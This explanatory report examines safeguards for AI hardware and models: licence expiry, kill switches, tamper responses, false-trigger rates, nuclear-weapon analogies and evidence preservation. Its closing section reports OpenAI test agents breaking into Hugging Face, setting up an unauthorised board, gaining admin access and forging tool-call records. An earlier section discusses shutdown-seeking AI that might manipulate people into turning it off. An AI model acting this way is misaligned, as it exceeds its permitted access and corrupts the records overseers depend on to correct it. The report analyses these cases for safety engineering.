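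| Length of licence | Longest use by a thief | Chance that a one-day outage stops an honest operator | Chance that a three-day outage does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 100% | 100% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 14% | 43% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 3% | 10% |

A one-day licence limits a thief to a day of use, but any outage of a day or more will stop an honest operator. With a 30-day licence, the operator will probably not notice a one-day outage, but a thief may get a month of use.

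Renewing early doesn't remove the conflict. An operator who renews a 30-day licence every day always has at least 29 days left, so an outage shorter than that won't stop the chip. But a thief who takes the chip also gets at least 29 days of use. The chip can't distinguish theft from an outage, because the licences stop arriving in both cases, so it runs equally long in both.

One way to ease the tradeoff is to cancel the allowance when the chip loses power, as both of Petrie's designs do. A thief who unplugs a server to carry it away then loses whatever remained of the current licence. But the 2024 design can store unused licences, which would still work after a restart. Cancelling the allowance also doesn't stop an owner who wants to evade a regulator, since he can leave the chip plugged in. An honest operator who loses power and network together may be unable to restart, even if the licence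 had weeks left.

The licensor is another point of failure. If it goes offline for two days, every chip with a one-day licence stops. If it permanently loses its signing keys, no chip can ever get another licence, and the stop becomes permanent. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so that there is time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a storage device.

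### A drone that can't tell jamming from capture

A military drone that has lost its radio link and satellite navigation may be flying through enemy jamming or sitting in a shielded enemy workshop. Its makers might want it to continue in the first case and erase its secrets in the second, but the signal loss is the same in both.

Events in the Baltic states have made this a practical problem. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at Russian ports came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours, according to *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (Military Times, 2026). One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station, and another exploded in Latvia. Officials and analysts thought the likely cause was Russian jamming, which drowns out navigation signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. It was unclear whether Russia was deliberately steering the drones.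 More have strayed since, including at least four in one night in November, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

In May, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said one option was to build "kill switches" into the drones, according to RBC-Ukraine. These would destroy a drone remotely and automatically if it left its course. That goes further than stopping the drone, although a drone that only stops its engine will also crash, possibly with its explosives still on board.

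Neither kind of trigger is reliable under electronic attack. Jamming can block a remote command, and spoofing falsifies the position data that an automatic trigger relies on. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, relaying a report in The Telegraph, explains that false signals place the drones much deeper inside Russia than they are, so they turn west towards NATO countries. The kill switch won't fire because the drone's own calculations show it still on course.

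If a dead-man's switch fired whenever the signals disappeared, Russia could bring down every drone that came within range of a jammer, including those that would otherwise have got through. A timer that relied on satellites for the time would also be vulnerable. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told The Telegraph that Russia also broadcasts times wrong by years or decades, which can make a drone's software crash.

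A better design would use evidence that a distant transmitter can't falsify. Some drones already navigate by comparing camera images with the terrain, and a kill switch could use the same images to check the course. Sensors could erase the drone's keys if someone opened the casing. Losing the signal alone would then trigger neither response.

### A hospital without a network

Suppose a hospital uses its own server to run a model that reads X-rays, and the server renews the model's seven-day licence every night. A cyberattack forces the hospital to disconnect from the internet for ten days. The model works normally for most of the first week and then stops, although nobody has touched the server. If the power fails briefly on the second day, the model may stop then, because the server loses the licence when it restarts.

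The hospital could have someone bring new licences on a storage device, or it could use a chip that slows down when its licence expires, since slow X-ray readings are much better than none. It could also keep a month of spare licences in a safe, but a burglar might steal them.

The right licence period depends on how much harm a stop would do and how much a thief would gain. A model that reads X-rays is of little use to a hostile state, and patients may suffer if it stops, so a long licence makes sense. A thief could use a company's most capable model for cyberattacks, so the company may prefer a short licence for it and pay for a second network connection.

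### One model in many places

Many copies of a popular model run at once, so it is unclear what it would mean for the model to stop itself. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies in five data centres, and one copy's watchdog detects a broken rule.

If just that copy stops, users will hardly notice. But the other 999 have the same weights and might do the same thing if they receive the same request. Data-centre software also commonly restarts stopped programs, so the copy may be running again within seconds unless the watchdog can prevent this.

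If one alarm stops all the copies, a single false alarm shuts down the whole service. Suppose each copy's watchdog has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, independently of the others. With 1,000 copies, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, so the service would stop on most days. The company could require alarms from several copies before stopping everything, but then an alarm from a single copy behaving dangerously would not stop the others.

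A dead-man's switch has a similar problem when a data centre loses contact with headquarters. If the copies running there stop, one broken cable can shut down a fifth of the service. If the data centre can issue its own signals, the copies will keep running when a cable breaks, but also when an intruder takes over the site.

### An AI with the goal of being shut down

A watchdog or licence stops an AI regardless of what the AI is trying to do. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. People would prevent the shutdown until the AI had done useful work, so it would do the work in order to be shut down.

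The obstacles would also serve as tripwires. Developers who worry that an AI will learn to hack could put its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and promise to open the safe after the AI completes certain tasks. If the AI learns to hack before then, it can open the safe itself and press the button, and it has no reason to use its new skill on anything else.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of shutting down is easier to specify than one like human flourishing, and that developers could train an AI to have it by rewarding the AI whenever it presses a shutdown button. They also think it would avoid a danger of many harmless-looking goals. An AI that has to make 1,000 paperclips might never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it could keep acquiring resources to recount them or make spares. An AI that aims to shut down can be sure it hasn't succeeded while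 it is still thinking, and once it has shut down, it can't do anything more.

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might produce disturbing pictures, or threaten something worse, until someone turned it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers would learn from this that their obstacles were badly designed, and could try again after the shutdown. They also suggest punishing bad behaviour with a "slow shutdown", which would leave the AI running but with too little computing power to cause trouble. In their view, critics would have to show that nobody can design effective obstacles.

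That is too much to expect of the critics. People can try again if the first failure is a disturbing picture, but trying again doesn't work if the AI has learned that people act fastest when the harm is greatest. A capable AI might do something irreversible on its first attempt.

There are other ways the plan could go wrong:

- **The AI may learn a slightly different goal.** If training makes it value pressing the button, it might disconnect the button and press it forever. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal more deeply into the training method.
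- **It may build other AIs to help with its work, and they may not seek shutdown.** Goldstein and Robinson expect it to choose safe helpers, because it would face the same risks from them that people face from AI.
- **It may count its copies as part of itself.** It might then try to destroy all of them, and perhaps much of the world, to make sure that it had really shut down. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge this danger but don't offer a specific solution.
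- **It may be less useful than other AIs.** Companies would then have a reason to build something else. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process and then giving the released models other goals, but they accept that those models would have no tripwire.

They also concede that their proposal doesn't help much with an AI that pretends to be safe during testing or one whose goals change later.

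Other researchers want an AI that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't prevent or cause the press, and otherwise work competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Goldstein and Robinson avoid the need for indifference by making shutdown the AI's only goal. They argue that this is easier to train, but it also creates an incentive to manipulate people.

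A shutdown-seeking AI would stop when it gained a certain ability or finished its work, even if nobody had interfered with it, so its shutdown is not a tamper response. It also has no sensor to detect theft. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model to have a different goal, and the tripwires would then have no effect. Goldstein and Robinson note that a running AI might resist losing its shutdown goal, but it couldn't do so while its weights were only stored on a thief's drive.

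## False triggers and missed triggers

If a network failure stops a hospital's X-ray model, the hospital can restart it with a new licence. A new licence wouldn't help if the same failure had led the safeguard to burn out the accelerator or erase the only copy of a key. A designer can prevent some of these false triggers by making the safeguard less sensitive, but a less sensitive safeguard will usually miss more real attacks.

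### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a device scores each measurement of the mesh around it. Heat and ageing make the score vary around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and a drill hole adds four points. The designer has to choose the score above which the device fires.

| Device fires above | Harmless readings that set it off | Drill holes it misses |
|---|---|---|
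| 2 points | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 points | 0.13% | 16% |
| 4 points | 0.003% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 makes false triggers about 700 times rarer, but the sensor then misses half of all drill holes. A better sensor would reduce both errors. If a hole added eight points, a threshold of 4 would give false-trigger and missed-trigger rates of 0.003% each. But an attacker could use a finer drill, whose holes add fewer points.

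The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, F the cost of a false trigger and M the cost of a missed attack. Firing is cheaper on average than doing nothing if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a missed attack costs $1 million. If the response only stops a program, and restarting it takes $100 of staff time, the device should fire even when the chance that the alarm is real is as low as 0.01%. If the response destroys a $30,000 accelerator, the device should fire only when that chance is at least 2.9%. If the response erases the only copy of research data worth $1 million, the chance should be at least 50%.

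### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

A safeguard that almost never misfires on one machine can misfire every few days in a large data centre. Take 100,000 accelerators, each with a 0.1% chance of a false trigger per year. Assume that one real attack happens each year and that the safeguard catches it 99% of the time. These figures are invented, but they give a sense of scale:

- false triggers: 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 a year
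- real triggers: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 a year
- share of triggers that are real: 0.99 / 100.99 ≈ 1%

When an accelerator in this fleet destroys itself, there is about a 99% chance that nobody was attacking it. If attacks came only once a decade, the chance would be 99.9%.

A 1% chance of a real attack is enough to justify stopping a program, but it doesn't justify destroying a $30,000 accelerator to prevent a $1 million loss. Destroying 100 accelerators a year would cost the operator $3 million and prevent slightly less than $1 million of damage. That expense would be reasonable if the attacker were trying to steal a leading AI model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

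### Requiring two sensors to agree

The operator could set the safeguard to fire only if two sensors agree, such as a mesh and a light detector. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, and an alarm stays on until someone resets it. If the errors are independent, the expected number of false triggers is

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year,

or one a decade. But a cooling failure or a power cut can upset both sensors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 5% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other sensor, about five false triggers a year remain. That is 50 times as many as the calculation for independent errors predicts.

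Requiring both sensors to agree also means that the safeguard does not fire if either one misses an attack. If each sensor independently detects 99% of attacks, both detect the same attack about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), so the share of missed attacks doubles from 1% to about 2%. The table compares this rule with three others.

| Safeguard fires if | False triggers a year, independent errors | False triggers a year, 5% shared causes | Attacks missed |
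|---|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor fires | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Either of two sensors fires | 200 | 195 | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors fire | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Any two of three sensors fire | 0.3 | 5 | 0.03% |

Two out of three looks like the best rule if sensors miss attacks at random, which is the assumption behind the last column. But an attacker chooses which sensors to disable. He has to disable two sensors to defeat a two-out-of-three rule, but only one if the rule requires both of two sensors to agree.

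*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne, suggests a secure enclosure with a network of sensors that can each trigger the response to tampering independently, so that an attacker has no single point to target. But if each enclosure had ten such sensors, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a false alarm, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 a year.

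Common causes also make losses cluster. An average of five a year could mean no losses for 20 years and then a cooling failure that destroys 100 accelerators in one afternoon. An operator can plan for five replacements a year much more easily than for 100 at once. Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of false triggers, and separate power supplies and cooling loops limit how many machines one fault can affect.

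### The "always/never" rule for nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons must meet a much stricter standard. A weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it and never at any other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, an official account of how the United States keeps its nuclear weapons safe and under control. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million. If each of the 100,000 accelerators met the one-in-a-billion standard, the chance of any false trigger over the fleet's lifetime would be about one in 10,000.

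Nobody could confirm such a figure by counting failures, so designers rely largely on physical barriers. A casing that blocks electrical energy surrounds the parts that set off the weapon. Signals can pass through it only via two switches called stronglinks. One responds to a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which a person must enter because the weapon doesn't store it. The other typically responds to a pattern that the weapon produces when it senses the expected flight path. Lightning is extremely unlikely to produce either pattern, and using two different patterns reduces the risk that a single flaw will defeat both switches.

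A very hot fire could still destroy a stronglink. Designers therefore add a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature. The weapon stops working before the fire is hot enough to break the stronglink.

Damage therefore tends to leave a nuclear weapon unable to fire. A bank's security module, by contrast, erases its keys when it loses power. That works well if the keys have a backup, but it is a poor choice for a device whose response can't be undone. The designer of an accelerator with a destructive capacitor could add the stronglink so that a power surge couldn't release the charge by accident. The designer would then have to make sure that an attacker couldn't save the chip by cutting the signal wire.

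Some weapons have additional controls that resemble those proposed for AI hardware:

- A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without a code.
- A command disablement system lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion.
- An active protection system detects unauthorised access and automatically damages or destroys critical parts.

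The last is a tamper response in the full sense, and neither it nor the command disablement system is on every weapon.

### When "always" and "never" conflict

Designers of nuclear weapons have to decide whether safety or reliability matters more. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) gives a list of military requirements in which safety comes first and operational reliability fourth.

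A safety device can also stop a weapon from working when it should. The W47 warhead, which the US Navy put on its first submarine-launched ballistic missiles in 1960, had a wire in its core to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. A motor was supposed to pull out the wire when the weapon was armed. According to Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 3*, engineers discovered a few years later that the wire could react with the plutonium and get stuck, making the warhead a dud. They eventually redesigned the warhead to be safe without the wire.

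Users may switch off a safeguard that gets in their way. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, gives an example from his career as a weapons engineer. The first bomb with the modern safety system was going onto ageing F-4 aircraft in Europe, which could not send the stronglink's signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it from the ground when they entered the permissive action link code. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so the aircraft stood on alert in peacetime with one of the bomb's two main protections disabled.

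The closest historical parallel to a self-destruct safeguard is the American plan to destroy nuclear weapons that an enemy was about to capture. By the early 1960s, troops in Europe had instructions to blow them up with explosive charges fixed to the outside. In 1960, scientists at Los Alamos found that, with certain bomb designs, an explosion in one weapon could affect others stored nearby, which they called the "POPCORN" problem. Stevens writes that when the US Army became concerned about destroying many weapons at once, Sandia offered to build a system to fire the charges at intervals. The offer wasn't accepted. The National Security Archive notes that Los Alamos scientists took up the problem again in 1975, when a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission said "there may be a problem".

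The person operating the trigger can also make a mistake. Accident records from the US Department of Defense (2023) describe a pilot in a chase aircraft who was following a missile to its target. He meant to send a standby signal to other aircraft and ships, but accidentally threw the remote firing switch and detonated the missile's warhead early.

The US military includes people when it measures reliability. Under a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, one measure is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to use a weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). A safeguard that waits for an engineer to confirm an alarm would need a similar measure, because the engineer might be asleep and miss the alarm.

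### How engineers show that a rocket will destroy itself

Space launches are a good public example of how to test a device that must destroy something on demand. A rocket that veers off course could hit a town, so many carry a flight termination system, which stops the engines or breaks up the rocket. The FAA's *Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System Design, Test, and Documentation* (2025), draft guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines reliability to cover both missed and false triggers, so the system must end the flight when required and must not end a flight that is going well.

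The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a confidence level of 95%. A copy of the rules that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026 has the same figure for the command control system, which sends the destruct order. To demonstrate this by testing alone, an engineer would need so many successes in a row that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would have no more than a 5% chance of producing them. If there are n trials and no failures, then

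0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2.

Showing with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion, the standard for nuclear weapons in normal conditions, would take about three billion trials without a failure.

Nobody is going to blow up 2,995 rockets, so companies predict the system's reliability from an analysis of its parts. The regulations require this analysis to include the effects of storage, transport, handling and maintenance, as well as any single fault that could disable the whole system. The FAA's draft guidance describes three kinds of supporting tests:

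1. Engineers test every unit that will fly for defects in materials and workmanship.
2. They subject sample units to conditions harsher than they expect in flight, and don't fly those units afterwards.
3. They test the complete system before launch.

The guidance also recommends duplicate parts that are physically separated, so that one fire or shock is less likely to disable both. If a system can't survive the conditions in which it might have to act, its reliability counts as zero.

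The draft guidance covers less dangerous flights, for which the FAA accepts a reliability of 0.900 at 95% confidence. A company could demonstrate that by testing alone with 29 trials, but the FAA lets companies meet this requirement, too, through design rules and the three kinds of tests.

Engineers can only predict the kinds of failure they have thought of. Miller and colleagues reported that a third of the nuclear weapon designs that had entered the US stockpile since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, although the designers had considered each one reliable and adequately tested when it entered service. Miller and colleagues worked at a weapons laboratory and were arguing against tighter limits on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to emphasise these failures. Still, the weapons laboratories had far more experience with their devices than anyone has with self-destructing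 AI accelerators.

### What AI hardware would have to show

There seem to be no published reliability trials of this kind for AI accelerators with a tamper response. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives and little loss of hardware reliability among their design goals, without giving a figure for either. O'Gara and colleagues call robust tamper protection an open challenge and say designers must also consider the effect on operations.

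It would be fairly practical to test the 0.1% false-trigger rate in the fleet example. A manufacturer could fit 2,995 accelerators with the safeguard, disconnect the part that destroys the chip, and run them for a year while recording every time the safeguard would have fired. If it never fired, the manufacturer could say with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.1% a year under those conditions.

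However, the calculation treats the accelerators as independent, even though 2,995 machines in one building share the same summer weather, power supply and maintenance crew. A one-year trial also gives little evidence of how a mesh behaves in its fifth year. It would be better to spread the accelerators over several sites, record for longer, and connect the destructive part only after the results were in.

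Missed triggers are harder to measure than false triggers. To show a 99% detection rate with 95% confidence, testers would have to break into 299 enclosures and have every break-in detected. Using cheap dummy chips would keep the cost manageable, but no list of 299 attacks can represent what a hostile state might try. Passing would show only that the enclosure detects the attacks on the list, and an attacker who learns what they are can look for others.

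### How one user froze 587 wallets

A well-documented accident with a self-destruct function happened in November 2017 on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Ethereum runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and release it according to fixed rules. The company Parity offered "multi-signature" wallets, which typically require several owners to approve a payment. The wallets shared one program, known as a library, to avoid storing the same code many times.

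Parity had put a new version of the library online in July, a day after thieves exploited a flaw in the old one, according to Condon in *Postmortem*. But Parity had never run the new version's setup function, which assigns an owner, so anyone could run the function and become the owner. The owner could delete the library with its "kill" function.

On 6 November, a user called devops199 did both. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote in *anyone can kill your contract*, a public GitHub discussion of the flaw. Another participant pointed out that devops199 had set the number of required signatures to zero. The wallets had no other code for sending money, and their owners couldn't point them to a replacement library.

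The accident froze 513,774.16 ether, Ethereum's currency, in 587 wallets, according to Parity's account, quoted by Sophos. Fortune (2017) reported early estimates of $150 million to $280 million. At the price Sophos gave, $330.50 per ether, the frozen ether was worth about $170 million. By mid-December the price had risen, and Hacking Distributed (2017) put the loss at $242 million. About $98 million of the frozen ether belonged to Polkadot, a project of Parity's founder, according to CoinDesk's *Parity Team Publishes Postmortem on $160 Million Ether Freeze*.

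The kill function worked as programmed. The mistake was to let one unverified person use it immediately, in a product whose main purpose was to require several people's approval. According to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, a user had warned Parity in August about the missing setup step and recommended running it, but Parity didn't act in time.

A single error also caused 587 losses because all the wallets depended on the same few lines of code in the shared library, though each might have looked independent to its owner. A fleet of accelerators that takes its destruct orders from one server would have the same weakness.

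Ethereum's Dencun upgrade restricted the self-destruct function in March 2024 (rya-sge, 2024, *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you*). The function can now delete a program only within the same transaction that created it. If called later, it only stops the current operation and sends the program's money to a chosen address. Under this rule, devops199 could not have deleted a library that had been online for months.

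The accident doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the change. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-6780*, which specifies the change, explains that deleting whole programs would be incompatible with a planned new way of storing data. Some developers had upgraded their programs by deleting them and putting new code at the same address. In an online discussion of *EIP-6780*, a critic warned that blocking such upgrades could itself freeze assets. In May 2026, *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposed removing the last cases in which the function can destroy ether.

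### Batteries, cold and transport

Security modules can also erase their keys without an attack, as the early bank modules did at every battery change. Public counts of such accidents are hard to find, but some of the causes are easy to predict from how the modules work.

A spare module can lose its keys if its battery runs out in storage. Sensors that erase keys in extreme cold can also be triggered in an unheated lorry in January. If the lorry is carrying 200 modules, all of them may erase their keys on the same night. A heavy knock could also cause a module with a movement sensor to erase its keys.

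An owner can avoid much of the risk by loading the keys after delivery. But a module may need one key from the factory to prove that it is genuine, and if it loses that key in transit, the owner may have to send it back. The manufacturer could turn off some sensors during transport, but that would give an attacker an opportunity to tamper with the module before it arrived.

Stevens recalls that the batteries and chargers for the equipment that controlled permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, began to become unreliable after the military received them. Sandia sent engineers to help the troops fix the equipment and to report the problems to its designers.

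Nuclear designers also list the conditions that a weapon must survive without losing reliability. The Department of Defense's examples include a temperature range and the shock of dropping a container up to two inches (five centimetres). With a similar list for AI accelerators, designers would know which events must never set off the safeguard, and buyers could test the hardware against it.

### Setting off the safeguard on purpose

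An attacker who wants to destroy a system may be able to do so by triggering its own safeguards. Setting off one sensor is enough, whereas someone trying to steal the key has to get past every sensor that could erase it. The attacker might use a drill or a can of freezing spray, or cut a cable, and doesn't need to understand the machine.

An attack through the network could be much worse. If a central server can order all 100,000 accelerators, at $30,000 each, to disable themselves, an intruder who takes over that server can destroy $3 billion of hardware. Petrie and Aarne note that in some designs, an attacker who compromises a single monitoring processor could sabotage the use of other chips. An attacker might also threaten to destroy the hardware and demand a ransom.

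The false-trigger rates in the fleet example don't include sabotage, because an attacker doesn't act at random. A safeguard that fires by accident once in 1,000 years on each machine could still fire on every machine in one day if someone steals the signing key for destruct orders.

One defence against sabotage is to keep the destructive action off the network, so that only sensors inside each enclosure can trigger it. A saboteur then has to visit each machine to destroy it. The owner can no longer send a command to disable stolen machines, but the machines can still stop working if their licences aren't renewed.

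Another defence is to limit how many accelerators can destroy themselves in an hour without a person's approval. With a limit of ten, a false command would cause $300,000 of damage in the first hour, and staff might have time to stop it. But if a gang broke into 50 machines at once, 40 of them would not destroy themselves. The machines would also have to communicate to keep count, and an attacker could interfere with that communication.

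### Making a mistake easier to undo

A designer who can't eliminate false triggers can try to reduce the harm they do by reserving stronger responses for stronger evidence. For example, a machine could stop the program and alert staff if one sensor fires, and erase its keys only if two agree. With the earlier figures, and 5% of false triggers coming from shared causes, the fleet would have about 190 unnecessary stops and five unnecessary erasures a year. However, a stopped machine still has its keys, and an attacker can learn from the first response which actions the sensors detect, then try something different on the next machine.

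A delay gives people time to cancel. If Parity's kill function had taken a week to take effect, wallet owners who noticed the order could have moved their money out. But the same delay would give a thief a week to extract the keys from a stolen server. An attacker can break into a module within seconds using shaped explosive charges, so the module has to erase its keys almost immediately.

Delays are more useful before physical destruction than before key erasure. A device could erase its keys at once and wait an hour before burning out the accelerator, while staff check whether the building's cooling has failed. This is safe only if an attacker needs more than an hour to disconnect the destructive circuit. The delay doesn't help if nobody is available to answer the alarm.

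Backups can reverse an erasure completely, and they cost little for a company that holds its model in several places. But a thief can steal the backup key, and a saboteur who plans ahead will try to destroy the backup first. The equivalent for hardware is a stock of spares. The fleet would need about 100 spares a year with one sensor, or five a year with two, plus enough to cover 100 failures in one afternoon.

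A recoverable lock makes an accelerator refuse to work until someone supplies a code. A false trigger then causes a few hours of downtime rather than a $30,000 loss. Petrie and Aarne want their system to be able to enforce its rules without destroying anything, though they would still permanently disable the hardware if its owner broke open the enclosure. But a thief can spend as long as he likes trying to defeat a recoverable lock, or he may get the code by bribing someone who has it.

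The proposals to rescue Parity's users had a similar problem, because they would have let people revive a deleted program by putting new code at its old address. Hacking Distributed warned that a program's creator could then destroy it and replace it with different code, so users could no longer rely on the rules they had agreed to. Ethereum's users never agreed on a rescue, and the money stayed frozen.

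## When a safeguard destroys evidence

Parity's accident was easy to reconstruct because Ethereum keeps a permanent public record of every transaction. Anyone could see which account had taken over the library and when it called the kill function. But if a tamper response in an AI server erases the keys to the machine's logs along with the keys to the model, nobody may be able to tell whether a thief, a faulty sensor or the AI itself triggered it.

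### What investigators need

Suppose an AI agent at a bank sends $2 million to the wrong account. A customer may have tricked it, an employee may have changed its instructions, someone may have tampered with the model, or the model may simply have made a mistake. Investigators need several kinds of record to tell these apart:

- The exact weights let them run the same model on the same task. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so they may have to repeat the task hundreds of times to see how often it goes wrong.
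- Prompts and outputs, including any written reasoning, show what people asked the model to do and how it responded.
- Tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software, show what it did.
- Working memory may hold text or code that the machine never saved to a drive.
- Access logs show who changed the model or its instructions.
- Sensor records show whether someone opened the case and which reading set off a safeguard.

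The main safeguards destroy different parts of this list.

| Safeguard | Weights | Prompts, outputs and tool calls | Working memory | Access logs and sensor records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing keys | Unreadable on that machine | Lost if the same keys protect them | Lost if the safeguard also cuts the power | Lost if they exist only inside the device |
| Destroying the accelerator | Intact on the drives | Intact on the drives | Lost | Lost if they exist only on the chip |
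| Shutdown | Intact | Intact if already saved | Lost | Intact if already saved |
| Self-destructive model | Ruined in the altered copy only | Intact | Intact | Intact |

The owner usually has other copies of the weights, but the logs are more likely to be unique. A designer can encrypt the logs with a separate key and erase only the key to the weights. The sensor records are especially useful after an accidental erasure, since they may be the only evidence that it was an accident.

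### What the records showed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In a later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it had recovered the agents' actions from logs on a computer they had used. It concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test.

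OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked. It shared this with two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion about the motive, finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. An AI classifier labelled this as the main motive for about 60 of 100 agents that had joined the attack at its peak. It labelled about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely.

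They worked from a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. The copy contained more than 70,000 messages and files. Together, these records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had alerted one.

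The researchers began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, but these covered only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. They learned that some agents had falsified their own transcripts only after OpenAI supplied a larger set. To check that this set was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more.

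Several gaps remained:

- In at least 96 transcripts, agents had tampered with the record of a tool call, for example by making it show one command while the machine ran another. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but a better forgery might have left no trace.
- When an agent's workspace crashed and restarted from an earlier state, the latest part of its transcript disappeared. The researchers estimate that this removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. One agent came across messages it had written and couldn't remember sending.
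- The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The researchers estimated the times of individual actions from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but couldn't rule it out.
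- Nobody could question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

That last gap limits what anyone can say about the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught it to misbehave. Investigators can't answer either question from transcripts alone, but OpenAI kept the weights, so someone could still test for both.

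Repairs can destroy evidence too. After the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the rebuild wiped an earlier message board as a side effect. But responders had preserved the old system's storage beforehand, according to OpenAI's technical report, which dates the first message to 12 May, presumably from that storage.

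### Legal duties to keep records

In US civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit, because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to make up for the harm. The court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the case against that party, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

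The rule doesn't cover information lost before the duty to preserve it arises, as the American Association for Justice points out. If a server erases its logs in March and its owner has no reason to expect a lawsuit until May, the owner hasn't broken the rule.

Criminal law depends more on intent. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record or "tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court decided that a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard had not broken this law, because a "tangible object" must be one used to record or preserve information. A drive full of model weights would presumably count, but an accelerator that held no data when it burned out might not.

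The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically (Article 12). The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

These logging duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

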